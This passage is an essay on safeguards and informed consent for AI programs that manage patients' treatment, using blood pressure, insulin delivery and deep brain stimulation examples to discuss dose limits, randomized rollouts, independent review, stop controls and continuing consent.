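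Even a list of good drugs allows bad combinations, so the program also needs limits on the total dose, the number of drugs and the pace of change. For blood pressure, a designer might allow one change a month and no more than three drugs without a clinician's review. If the third drug does not bring the reading into range, the program should alert a person to look for the cause, which could be a faulty cuff, missed tablets or another illness.

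The evidence for such limits is indirect. In the ACCORD trial, the extra deaths occurred among patients whose glucose stayed high despite intensive treatment. Merely starting a drug can also be dangerous. In CAST's second trial, moricizine caused about 2 extra deaths or cardiac arrests per 100 patients in the first two weeks. A program that tried three drugs with that risk, one after another, would raise the patient's risk of death or cardiac arrest by about 6 percentage points.

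The limits should apply to the total change over several months as well as to each step. However, they can delay urgent treatment. A person with a systolic pressure of 190 mm Hg should not have to wait a month for each adjustment, so the program should refer them to a doctor immediately.

### Randomized rollout with death and hospital records

In a randomized rollout, a developer gives the program to a randomly chosen half of eligible users and makes the others wait, perhaps for a year. Researchers then compare deaths and hospital stays in the two groups. This tests all of the program's effects together, including those on doctors and patients, so no one has to guess where the harm will come from.

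Studies of hospital software that warns doctors about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, show why the random choice matters. The software looks for changes in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* compared patients before and after a hospital introduced alerts. Deaths within 30 days fell from 36.7 to 30.5 percent. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (2024), seven of ten nonrandomized studies found that alerts improved outcomes, but randomized trials found less benefit and possible harm.

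*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomized trial with 6,030 patients in six hospitals. Physician's Weekly reports that patients whose doctors received alerts were just as likely to get worse, need dialysis or die as patients whose doctors did not. At the two nonteaching hospitals, 15.6 percent of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6 percent in the group without alerts.

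The result from those two hospitals could be partly due to chance, since it concerns only a subgroup. In Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021), Wilson wondered whether doctors had given too much intravenous fluid or become distracted, but said the cause was unclear. He also said that most institutions would not have tested the alerts systematically. The software only displayed a message, so a program that chooses treatments should be tested at least as carefully.

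*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of kidney injury, which doctors judge largely by creatinine, but not with fewer deaths. A developer who looked only at kidney function would have judged the alerts successful.

A rollout can still be too small to reliably detect a difference in deaths. Wilson and colleagues' trial had about 3,000 patients in each group and a death rate near 10 percent, so it could reliably detect only a difference of about 2 percentage points or more. Medicare's randomized evaluation of its ACCESS payment test has a similar weakness.

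Researchers also need death and hospital records, because users who die or become seriously ill may stop opening the app, and an analysis of only active users could make a deadly program look safe. Heneghan and colleagues describe a review of 235 trials in which 19 percent of the results lost statistical significance under certain assumptions about missing participants' outcomes.

A company that runs thousands of N-of-1 trials could also combine their records, if it recorded deaths, to detect a lethal effect that no single participant's trial could show. If 10,000 people ran the encainide trial and died at the rates in CAST's final count, about 136 would die during periods on the drug and 62 during periods on placebo. The combined records would still miss harms that take years to develop.

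### Independent review and a stop control

A rollout protects people only if someone examines the results and can act on them. That person's income should not depend on the program's success. Like CAST's monitoring board, the reviewer needs to set a threshold for harm in advance, such as a difference in deaths that would stop new enrollment.

Review boards can miss harm at first, as the torcetrapib trial's board did until shortly before the study ended. A board that stops programs too readily could also mistake random variation for harm and end a program that helps people.

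N-of-1 trials may get no independent review if a company describes them as ordinary care. The ethics paper *N-of-1 Trials* proposes that these trials can go ahead without full ethics board review if the drug is approved or otherwise justified for the patient, the trial adds no burdensome measurements, and researchers report results only for individuals. This is sensible for one doctor and one patient, but a company could meet all three conditions in each of 100,000 trials, and nobody would be responsible for checking how many participants had died.

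The patient and the clinician also need a way to stop the program immediately. This control should return the patient to a plan that a clinician has already approved. It must not stop every treatment, since a person with type 1 diabetes could die without insulin, and suddenly stopping a beta blocker can be dangerous. The control does not help when nobody has noticed the harm, so it cannot replace the review of deaths.

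### Which safeguard catches which failure?

The last column considers a program that wants to give encainide to heart attack survivors with extra beats.

| Safeguard | Failure it catches | Would it have caught encainide? |
|---|---|---|
| N-of-1 trial | A treatment that does not work for this person, or causes symptoms that quickly come and go | No, the drug suppressed the extra beats |
| Target range with a lower limit | Pushing a marker too far | No, oversuppression was not the problem |
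| Paired measures | A harm that someone predicted and can measure | No, warning symptoms were about as common on placebo |
| Only treatments with outcome evidence | A drug that improves a marker but has no proven benefit for patients | Yes, before anyone took it |
| Limits on dose and number of changes | Escalating treatment and risky combinations | No, one drug at a normal dose was enough to kill |
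| Randomized rollout with death and hospital records | Unexpected harm, if enough people take part | Yes, but only after some had died |
| Independent review and a stop control | A harmful program that continues despite the evidence | Yes, if the reviewers had randomized data on deaths |

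## What does valid consent to AI health management require?

Valid consent to AI health management requires that a person understands what the program aims for and what it may do without asking, freely accepts both, and can change or withdraw permission at any time. This is harder than consenting to a single treatment because nobody knows at the start which treatments the program will choose later. The target needs consent because it involves a tradeoff. Aiming for a systolic blood pressure below 130 mm Hg, for example, means accepting some side effects in return for a lower risk of stroke, and people reasonably disagree about how many are acceptable.

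### The elements of consent

Informed consent is a person's free and informed permission for others to do something to them that they would otherwise have no right to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that this practice replaced an older ethos in which doctors decided and patients trusted them. Another encyclopedia entry with the same title lists seven components of informed consent from the bioethicists Beauchamp and Childress. The table covers the five that matter most here.

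| Element | Consent to one operation | Consent to a program that keeps making decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The patient can weigh the decision today | The patient may lose this ability while the program keeps running |
| Disclosure | The surgeon describes the risks of the operation | Nobody can list the side effects of drugs the program has not chosen yet |
| Understanding | The patient knows what the surgeon will do | The patient may understand the goal but not the means |
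| Voluntariness | The patient is free to refuse | The patient may join freely but later find it hard to leave |
| Authorization | The patient permits a named procedure | The patient permits a range of actions with unclear limits |

Capacity is usually the easiest element to establish at the start. *Decision-Making Capacity* (Hawkins and Charland, 2008) explains that the law in many Western countries presumes adults can make their own medical decisions.

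*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that a capable person who chooses freely must also understand what she is authorizing. She doesn't need to understand how the software works. Some opponents of a duty to explain medical AI, quoted in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, point out that patients have never needed to know a treatment's mechanism, only its risks and benefits. This is a good argument for a drug whose side effects researchers have measured. But an optimizer's risks depend on choices it has not made yet, so its users also need to know the limits on those choices.

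### Did Ruth agree to be tired?

Suppose Ruth, who is 70, has an average systolic pressure of 138 mm Hg and tells an AI program to get it below 130. The program adds a beta blocker. A month later her average is 128, but she is too tired for her evening walk.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people consent to an action under some description of it. Ruth's description was "lower my blood pressure", which does not mention tiredness. However, consent to a treatment normally covers the side effects the patient has heard about and accepted. If someone told Ruth that the program might add a drug that often causes tiredness, and she agreed, the program had her permission to start it. If nobody told her, it did not, since she may have been picturing less salt and more exercise.

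Continuing the drug is a separate decision from starting it, because Ruth now knows what the tiredness is like. Patients can withdraw consent to an invasive treatment at any point. A good doctor would ask about side effects at the next visit and decide with Ruth whether to go on. A program that measures only blood pressure would record a success without checking for side effects. Ruth's original permission may therefore cover starting the drug, but it does not cover continuing indefinitely without anyone checking how she feels.

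Ruth's ability to complain isn't enough, because she may put her tiredness down to age, especially if the program changed her tablets without much discussion. She could also blame the drug wrongly, as many people in the SAMSON trial did with statins, and an N-of-1 trial could help her find out. Either way, somebody has to ask whether the drug is the cause, and whoever runs the program is better placed to do that than a patient who doesn't know what to look for.

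Another defense is that Ruth would have agreed if anyone had asked. Doctors rely on this kind of presumed consent when a patient is unconscious and they can't reach the family. Ruth is awake and has a phone, so the program can ask her.

### The target is a value judgment

Whether the drug is worth taking depends a lot on Ruth's own priorities, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose she has a 10 percent risk of a major cardiovascular event over the next ten years. In Zeng and colleagues' analysis of blood pressure trials, each 5 mm Hg fall cut such events by about 10 percent, so a 10 mm Hg fall would reduce her risk to about 8.1 percent. Among 1,000 people like Ruth, about 19 would avoid an event, while the other 981 would take the drug for ten years without that benefit.

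If an event costs five years of good health on average, the drug gains each person

0.019 × 5 = 0.095 years,

or about 35 days over the decade. That is three and a half days a year, about 1 percent of the time. Tiredness that made every day just 1 percent worse would cancel the benefit.

The five-year figure is invented, and Ruth may not want to treat all years alike. She might accept a lot of tiredness to avoid a disabling stroke if she nursed a parent through one, or she might prefer the higher risk if her evening walk is the best part of her day. Trial data can be used to estimate the 19 events, but not to decide how she should weigh them against her walks. A guideline committee, Medicare or a software company that sets a target of "below 130" has already chosen a weighting.

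Some people who use automated insulin delivery can already adjust their glucose target themselves. Lakshman, Hartnell and colleagues (2024), in *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults*, interviewed 11 people with type 1 diabetes who had used a fully automated system for eight weeks. Participants could set their target anywhere from about 79 to 198 mg/dL. One man raised his target until he had only occasional lows, settling at about 117 mg/dL. Two others raised their targets overnight, which stopped low-glucose alarms from waking them.

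A blood pressure program could give Ruth a similar choice within limits set by her doctor. She might choose a target of 135 and no beta blocker. The limits matter because people can choose badly. For example, someone might set a very low target if they believe lower is always better.

### What should people be told?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three legal standards for what doctors must disclose: what their profession normally discloses, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what the particular patient would want to know. The professional standard is of little use for health AI, which is too new to have settled customs. The individual standard may be easier to meet than it used to be, because a program can ask each person what matters to them. A violinist, for example, would want to know about a small risk of tremor.

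Under the reasonable patient standard, Ruth should learn at least five things before she starts.

| What to disclose | What Ruth might read |
|---|---|
| The target | The program aims for an average systolic pressure of 115 to 129 mm Hg. |
| How well it tracks outcomes | In trials, lowering pressure with established drugs prevented strokes and heart attacks. Nobody has tested whether people who use this program live longer. |
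| Who earns money from it | The company earns more if enough of its patients reach the target. |
| What it may do unasked | It may adjust the dose of your current drug within limits set by your doctor. It must ask before adding a drug. |
| How to stop it | Press "pause" or call this number. You will go back to the plan you agreed with your doctor, and your other care will not change. |

How an organization is paid matters even if everyone is honest. Under Medicare's ACCESS payment test, for example, an organization can lose income when patients miss their targets. Ruth would probably want to know this before asking the organization whether a beta blocker is worth the tiredness it can cause.

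The way a program presents the numbers also matters. It could accurately tell Ruth that the drug cuts her risk by 19 percent, or that it helps 19 people in 1,000 over ten years. The first sounds far more impressive. A program rewarded for lowering blood pressure should not choose between them unsupervised. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, an October 2026 review, concludes that current evidence does not support letting AI obtain consent on its own, although software can help patients learn about their options beforehand.

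The law requires much less than the table lists. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, the EU's AI Act has required disclosure since August 2, 2026 when a patient interacts directly with an AI system, and Italian law requires it whenever AI is used in a patient's care. Ruth could receive such a notice and still not know what the program is optimizing for. The same review sensibly recommends matching disclosure to importance, since a separate form for every background algorithm would make the important facts hard to find.

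Patients also need to know who is responsible. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* warns that when several AI agents produce a recommendation together, patients may struggle to trace it to one accountable source, which could make their consent invalid. Having a named clinician who can explain and reverse the decision would help patients more than following the agents' reasoning themselves, which valid consent should not require.

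### Four models of continuing consent

Ruth cannot agree to every decision in advance, so her consent has to continue in some form. The table compares four ways to arrange this.

| Model | What Ruth agrees to | What happens when the drug makes her tired |
|---|---|---|
| Broad authorization | The program may do whatever it predicts will reach the target | Treatment continues unless she objects |
| Approval for each action | Each change separately | She approved the drug, but nobody asks again until the next change |
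| Dynamic consent | Permissions that she can revise, with new questions when something important changes | The program asks about side effects, and she decides whether to continue |
| Ulysses contract | A plan that her later self cannot easily cancel | Treatment may continue even if she objects |

Broad authorization works well for small changes that are easy to reverse. An automated insulin pump makes 288 decisions a day, too many for anyone to approve individually. Bioethicists usually disapprove of giving a doctor complete freedom in advance, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as easier to accept an arrangement in which others decide until the patient asks to take over again. The weakness of this arrangement is that Ruth has to notice a reason to ask for control back.

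People soon stop reading frequent requests for approval, and someone who taps "yes" without reading has in effect given broad authorization. A person can also approve each step without approving where the steps lead. Ruth might accept a second drug in March and a third in June without anyone asking whether she wants to take three drugs to gain the last few points.

Dynamic consent comes from research with stored blood and tissue samples, where donors can use a website to change what researchers may do with their samples. *Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI*, a 2026 review, lists it among proposed remedies for the way opaque AI systems weaken consent. The program could ask Ruth for consent again after a new type of drug, a new symptom, a major software update or a change in how the company earns money. The designer still decides which changes are important, so a program that never asks about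 tiredness would also miss it as a reason to renew her consent.

A Ulysses contract is a commitment that binds a person's later self. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his pleas to be released. Some people with bipolar disorder make similar plans, asking doctors to treat them during a future manic episode even if they refuse treatment then.

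If Ruth had asked the program to ignore complaints for six weeks, because tiredness from a new drug sometimes fades, that request should not bind her. Her tiredness gives her information she lacked when she signed, and it does not make her irrational. Ulysses, by contrast, had good reason to distrust his later judgment because the Sirens' song would cloud it. The program could remind Ruth of her earlier reasons and perhaps suggest waiting another week. This would preserve most of the benefit of her request while leaving her free to stop, though she should still get medical advice first.

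Valid consent is harder to obtain when a treatment changes a person's judgment. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* discusses a 62-year-old Dutch man with Parkinson's disease whose brain stimulator left him in a permanent manic state. Doctors considered him unable to consent while it was on. With it off, he could decide but was severely disabled. He chose then to have it on, although this meant living in a psychiatric hospital, and his doctors followed that choice. An AI optimizer that adjusts drugs affecting mood or alertness could create the same problem. A person should therefore choose in advance whose judgment counts if the treatment changes their own.

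For most people, a mixture would work better than any single model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that consent needs to be more thorough when a treatment is riskier or involves contested values, or when the practitioner has a conflict of interest and little supervision. Ruth's program could adjust doses within a narrow range without asking, ask before it adds a drug, and check two weeks later how she feels. Similarly, the software in Utah's prescription pilot can renew a drug but not start one. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene, so patients there cannot count on federal rules for protection.

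### Can handing over control be an exercise of autonomy?

Beauchamp and Childress describe an autonomous person as someone who acts freely on a self-chosen plan. Such a plan can include leaving the details to others, as people do when they hire an accountant. Informed consent is also a right, not a duty. If Ruth would rather spend her time with her grandchildren than study blood pressure drugs, making her approve every dose would override a choice that is hers to make.

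Many people who have handed over control say they feel freer. Most of the 11 people Lakshman and colleagues interviewed were apprehensive at first, and one man said people with diabetes come to think only they can control it. All of them came to trust the system, usually within a couple of weeks, and several compared it to a holiday from diabetes. In a questionnaire, all 18 respondents were happy to have their glucose controlled automatically. However, scores on standard scales showed no clear change in diabetes distress or in confidence about handling low glucose, perhaps because the study was small.

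Users usually came to trust automated insulin systems by seeing good results. Hagan, Griffin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 users of commercial systems in England and 12 partners of users for *Exploring the Use of Hybrid Closed‐Loop Systems*. Many distrusted the technology until they saw their glucose improve. In *Interviews with Indigenous Māori with type 1 diabetes*, some users admitted overriding the system whenever they had doubts, and later thought this had been counterproductive.

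This trust is reasonable in type 1 diabetes, where trials have shown that better glucose control prevents complications. But users came to trust the program by watching the biomarker it controlled. A heart attack survivor on encainide could have come to trust the drug in the same way, by watching the extra heartbeats disappear. People's growing confidence in a program is therefore poor evidence that its target is right.

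### What brain stimulation patients say about control

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrodes implanted in the brain. With conventional devices, clinicians choose the settings, and the stimulation stays constant between visits. *Changes in Patients’ Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) found that its 52 participants wanted less control over the device after surgery, although the researchers had expected them to want more. The participants also felt more in control of their lives. Among the 39 with complete interviews, the share who gave reasons for wanting no control rose from 54 percent before surgery to 77 percent six months after.

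These patients had handed control to clinicians they could talk to, so the result may not apply to software. Adaptive deep brain stimulation is a closer comparison because the device adjusts its own output in response to a brain signal called beta activity. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 57 percent of the researchers interviewed raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control. One researcher thought people might accept automatic control of a tremor more easily than automatic control of their mood, which is closer to their sense of who they are.

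Beta activity is an imperfect target. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a 2026 review, reports that it explains only about 17 to 20 percent of the differences between patients in the severity of movement symptoms. The review also describes the ADAPT-PD trial, in which about 45 percent of patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though it gave them fewer hours of good movement without troublesome involuntary movements. An optimizer that scored only those hours would have switched them back to continuous stimulation. The patients knew which mode they were using, so expectation may explain part of the preference, but they may also have valued something the measure left out, such as more predictable days.

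The same trial shows how a true statistic can mislead someone who is deciding whether to consent. Medtronic, which makes the device, advertises that 98 percent of patients preferred adaptive stimulation. That percentage is based on 45 of the 68 patients enrolled, because the analysis left out 23 who could not tolerate adaptive stimulation or whose brain signals were too weak. Of all 68 patients, 43 (63 percent) chose to stay on it. A patient who has not yet tried the device needs the 63 percent figure, because they cannot know in advance whether they would be among the 45.

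Trying both options at home may be the best preparation for a decision. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, eight patients spent two weeks on each mode before choosing, and six chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. Ruth could do the same with her beta blocker, since she can't learn from a leaflet how tired she will feel.

### Bryan Johnson's algorithm

The American technology entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, who spends heavily on trying to slow his own aging, has taken delegation unusually far. He says he lets an algorithm decide what he eats because he believes it looks after him better than he can, though in practice a team of doctors uses his measurements to design the regimen. He has also described taking decisions about food away from "Evening Bryan", the version of himself who used to overeat at night. This resembles a Ulysses contract, except that Johnson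 can break it whenever he likes.

Johnson also founded a public leaderboard that ranks people by DunedinPACE, the biological-age clock that improved in the CALERIE diet trial. Shaywitz (2025) notes in *From Optimization to Agency* that Johnson was proudly in first place. Johnson can validly consent to pursue this score if he understands that it is unproven as a target, but his consent does not make the target more reliable.

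He also kept the ability to stop. In 2024 Johnson announced that he had given up rapamycin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, after taking it for almost five years in the hope of living longer. He said he stopped because of side effects, including infections and raised glucose. A rich man with his own medical team can notice and act on such problems much more easily than most users of a health app.

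### Dependence, lost skills and pressure from insurers

People who hand over a task can lose the ability to do it themselves. After eight weeks on fully automated insulin, most of the people Lakshman and colleagues interviewed struggled to go back to counting carbohydrates and entering doses before meals. Nearly all recovered the habit within days, but one man still sometimes forgot his insulin several months later. Another had started eating more junk food because he no longer had to think about what he ate.

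Eight weeks is too short to show what happens after ten years. By then, a person might stay with a program mainly because they could no longer manage without it, which would make their freedom to leave less meaningful. Occasional practice at managing without the program and a written backup plan would help. Both are essential for a treatment such as insulin, where a pump failure can quickly become dangerous.

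Shaywitz objects more broadly that programs built around metrics neglect people's sense that they can shape their own lives. He cites the psychologist Martin Seligman, who compares the risk from pessimism to smoking two to three packs of cigarettes a day. This comparison rests on correlations, and poor health can itself make people pessimistic. Shaywitz acknowledges there is little evidence that teaching optimism improves health on a large scale. The interviews with insulin users also suggest that giving up one tedious task can make people feel more capable in the rest of their lives.

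Pressure from insurers could be a more serious problem. Sadowski (2024), in *Why an ‘AI health coach’ won’t solve the world’s chronic disease problems*, predicts insurance plans with an AI life coach that would tell insurers and doctors when people ignore its advice. If Ruth stopped taking her beta blocker to enjoy her walks again, such a system might record her as not following treatment.

Philosophers usually define coercion as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than they are or should be. This definition makes insurance discounts hard to judge. Suppose one insurer charges $500 a month and takes $50 off for customers who accept the AI coach, while another charges $450 and adds $50 for those who refuse. Customers pay the same amounts under both plans, but the first looks like an offer and the second like a threat. Whether Ruth could afford to refuse is a more useful question.

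Patients may also fear that a doctor or clinic will treat them worse if they decline. *Artificial Intelligence in Telemedicine* proposes giving patients the right to have only humans review a clinical decision, with no effect on the quality or availability of their care. This right would be of little use if patients had to wait three months for the review.

### When does an experiment on one person become research?

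Research on people normally needs approval from an ethics board, while ordinary care does not. HHS's *The Belmont Report*, which a US national commission wrote in 1979, separates the two by purpose. Care aims solely to help an individual patient and has a reasonable expectation of success, whereas research aims to test a hypothesis and produce more general knowledge. The commission wanted any activity with an element of research to be reviewed.

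US regulations define research in two ways, which Marshall University sets out side by side. Under the Common Rule, which covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, research is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". Under FDA rules, it is any experiment that involves a test article, such as a drug or medical device, and one or more people. The table applies both definitions to Ruth's program.

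| What the company does | Is it research? |
|---|---|
| Alternates an approved drug and a placebo to find out whether the drug makes Ruth tired, and uses the result only for her | Probably care |
| Runs 10,000 such trials to learn how often the drug causes tiredness, and publishes the answer | Research in purpose, but the Common Rule may not apply to a company without federal funding |
| Randomly gives users one of two versions of the program to see which lowers blood pressure more | Disputed, because the company may call it product improvement |
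| Tests new medical software that the FDA has not authorized, on Ruth alone | Possibly research under FDA rules, even with one patient |

A program that learns from its users does not fit neatly into either research or practice. *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics* (Beauchamp and Saghai, 2012) calls the Belmont approach a "segregation model" because it treats the two as separate categories. When a learning program changes Ruth's dose, the change both treats her and produces data for treating others. If any element of research triggers review, nearly every such program needs review.

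It is useful to distinguish what the program does to Ruth for her own sake from what it does for the sake of other people. Suppose it calculates a 95 percent chance that her current drug suits her better than an alternative. Trying the alternative can still be good care if the aim is to learn something that could improve her own treatment for years. If the program tries it mainly to collect data for future users, Ruth has become a research participant and should be told. Otherwise she will naturally assume that the program chose each treatment for her benefit, a mistake that is common even among people who have knowingly joined a clinical trial.

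*Technological Advances in Healthcare and Medical Deontology* argues for viewing any treatment that involves AI as potentially experimental. That is too broad, since some automated insulin systems have already done well in randomized trials, but it makes more sense for a program that combines drugs in ways nobody has tested. Similarly, the Belmont commission did not consider innovation to be research in itself, but wanted radically new procedures to be formally researched at an early stage.

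An ethics board could review the program as a whole, and again after major changes, without examining every user's trial. Calling the program "care" should not exempt it from review, because a company that earns more when readings improve has a conflict of interest whether the program is called care or research. Research usually has stricter rules on the grounds that researchers seek knowledge while clinicians seek to help the patient. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many researchers are devoted to their participants, and some clinicians mainly want to make money.

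CMS requires additional consent for devices in the FDA's TEMPO pilot, which is a modest precedent. Organizations must tell patients that the device is part of a pilot and that the FDA will receive some of their data.

### People who cannot consent

Some of the people who could gain most from automated care cannot consent to it. One man whom Lakshman and colleagues interviewed suggested offering fully automated insulin delivery to people with dementia, who may be unable to count carbohydrates. They may also be unable to report that something is wrong.

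Someone else then has to decide for the person. For research, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 46.102 Definitions* (2014) allows a "legally authorized representative" to consent on a person's behalf, and similar arrangements exist for ordinary care. The representative should consider what the person would have wanted from the biomarker target, not only whether the readings are good. HHS's report says that people with diminished autonomy are entitled to protection, and that others should reassess their condition from time to time.

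If Ruth developed dementia, her earlier permission should not continue automatically. She gave it on the understanding that she could complain and stop the program, and she might no longer be able to do either. A representative would need to renew the permission, probably with tighter limits. The program might have to ask before any change in treatment, and a caregiver could report whether she was sleeping more or had stopped going out. If she kept pulling off the blood pressure cuff, that would count as an objection even if she could not explain it.

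A short loss of capacity is easier to plan for. Severe low blood glucose can leave a person too confused to make decisions, and an automated pump is useful partly because it can then cut off insulin without the user's approval. The user agreed in advance to this for exactly such a situation and has no reason to want anything else.

Parents normally give permission for their children. The Code of Federal Regulations categorizes research with children by its risk and by whether the child could benefit directly. Older children can also speak for themselves. In *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents*, 82 percent of respondents were happy with automatic control, but 27 percent thought the program responded poorly to their glucose levels, particularly high ones. A parent who looked only at the average reading could miss that complaint. When teenagers become adults,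 their parents' permission ends, and they should be able to choose their own targets.
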